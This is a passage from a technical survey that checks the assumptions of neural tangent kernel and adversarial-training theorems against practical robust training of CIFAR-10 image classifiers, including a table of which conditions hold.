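In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues studied how the kernel changes during clean and adversarial training. Under adversarial training, the kernel changed quickly and settled on a different, more robust kernel than under clean training. When they froze this kernel and trained a classifier on its features using only unperturbed images, the classifier still resisted attacks to some degree. A classifier trained on attacked images with a frozen kernel reached 76.1% accuracy under PGD at radius $4/255$ on CIFAR-10.

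The random starting kernel therefore does not describe these networks, and the features that matter for robustness form during training. But once the kernel has settled, training a linear model on its features loses little performance, and the theory's regret argument would still apply to that later phase, with no error from linearisation.

Proving this would require starting the analysis at the weights reached after the first phase. Existing proofs cannot start there because they rely on independent Gaussian weights, both to bound the number of neurons that switch and to find a robust network nearby, and trained weights are not independent. One would also have to explain how the first phase produces a robust kernel, which is probably harder.

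Clean training also violates the lazy-training assumption that the kernel stays nearly constant. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning*, found that the kernel of a practical network changes rapidly during the first few epochs and more slowly afterwards. Adversarial training differs in that the learned kernel depends on the attack.

### Which conditions hold

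The table judges each condition against image classifiers such as those above.

| Condition | Practical robust training | Clean theory |
|---|---|---|
| width above the stated bound | violated | violated too |
| kernel stays close to its random start | violated | violated too |
| perturbation sets with different labels are disjoint | met on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ | no counterpart |
| all training points are well separated | roughly met without near-duplicates | needs only non-parallel inputs, which is met |
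| no parallel perturbed inputs (certified training) | roughly met | needs only non-parallel inputs, which is met |
| radius below the limit for interval bounds | violated | no counterpart |
| linear separability with a margin (width-free theorem) | violated on CIFAR-10 | violated too by similar theorems |
| few layers, some of them untrained | violated | mostly violated too |
| gradient descent on all examples with tiny steps | violated | violated too |
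| convex loss with a bounded slope | roughly met | met by the logistic theorems |
| attack stays within the permitted set | met | no counterpart |

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues holds for any positive separation $\gamma$, a condition that most of CIFAR-10 probably satisfies. However, its width bound is exponential in $1/\gamma$, which makes the theorem useless for practical networks.

Wang and colleagues' assumption about parallel inputs also roughly holds. On CIFAR-10 at radius $8/255$, a perturbation changes the direction of a typical image vector by at most 3.4 degrees, so any two images more than 7 degrees apart satisfy the assumption. Two copies of the same picture at different brightness levels violate it. Black pixels violate the requirement that every pixel be at least $\rho$, but rescaling the images fixes this.

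The training procedure also differs in ways the table doesn't list. Practical training updates the weights on small random batches, lowers the step size on a schedule, and normalises the activations of each layer. A common recipe for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 runs for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images, or about 78,000 steps. Du and colleagues' theorem for ordinary training gives a step count of order $10^{10}$ at $n=50{,}000$, even with the largest possible $\lambda_0$, and each step uses every example.

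The assumption about the loss differs less from practice. Image classifiers usually have ten or more outputs and use the cross-entropy loss, which generalises the logistic loss to several classes. Gao and colleagues state that their theorem for deep networks covers cross-entropy. They prove it for a single output and say that extending it to several is not hard.

Practical training meets the condition on the attack more completely than the theorems' other conditions, because PGD projects every perturbed image back into the permitted box. But the guarantee covers only the attack used in training, whereas published accuracies are measured against stronger attacks.
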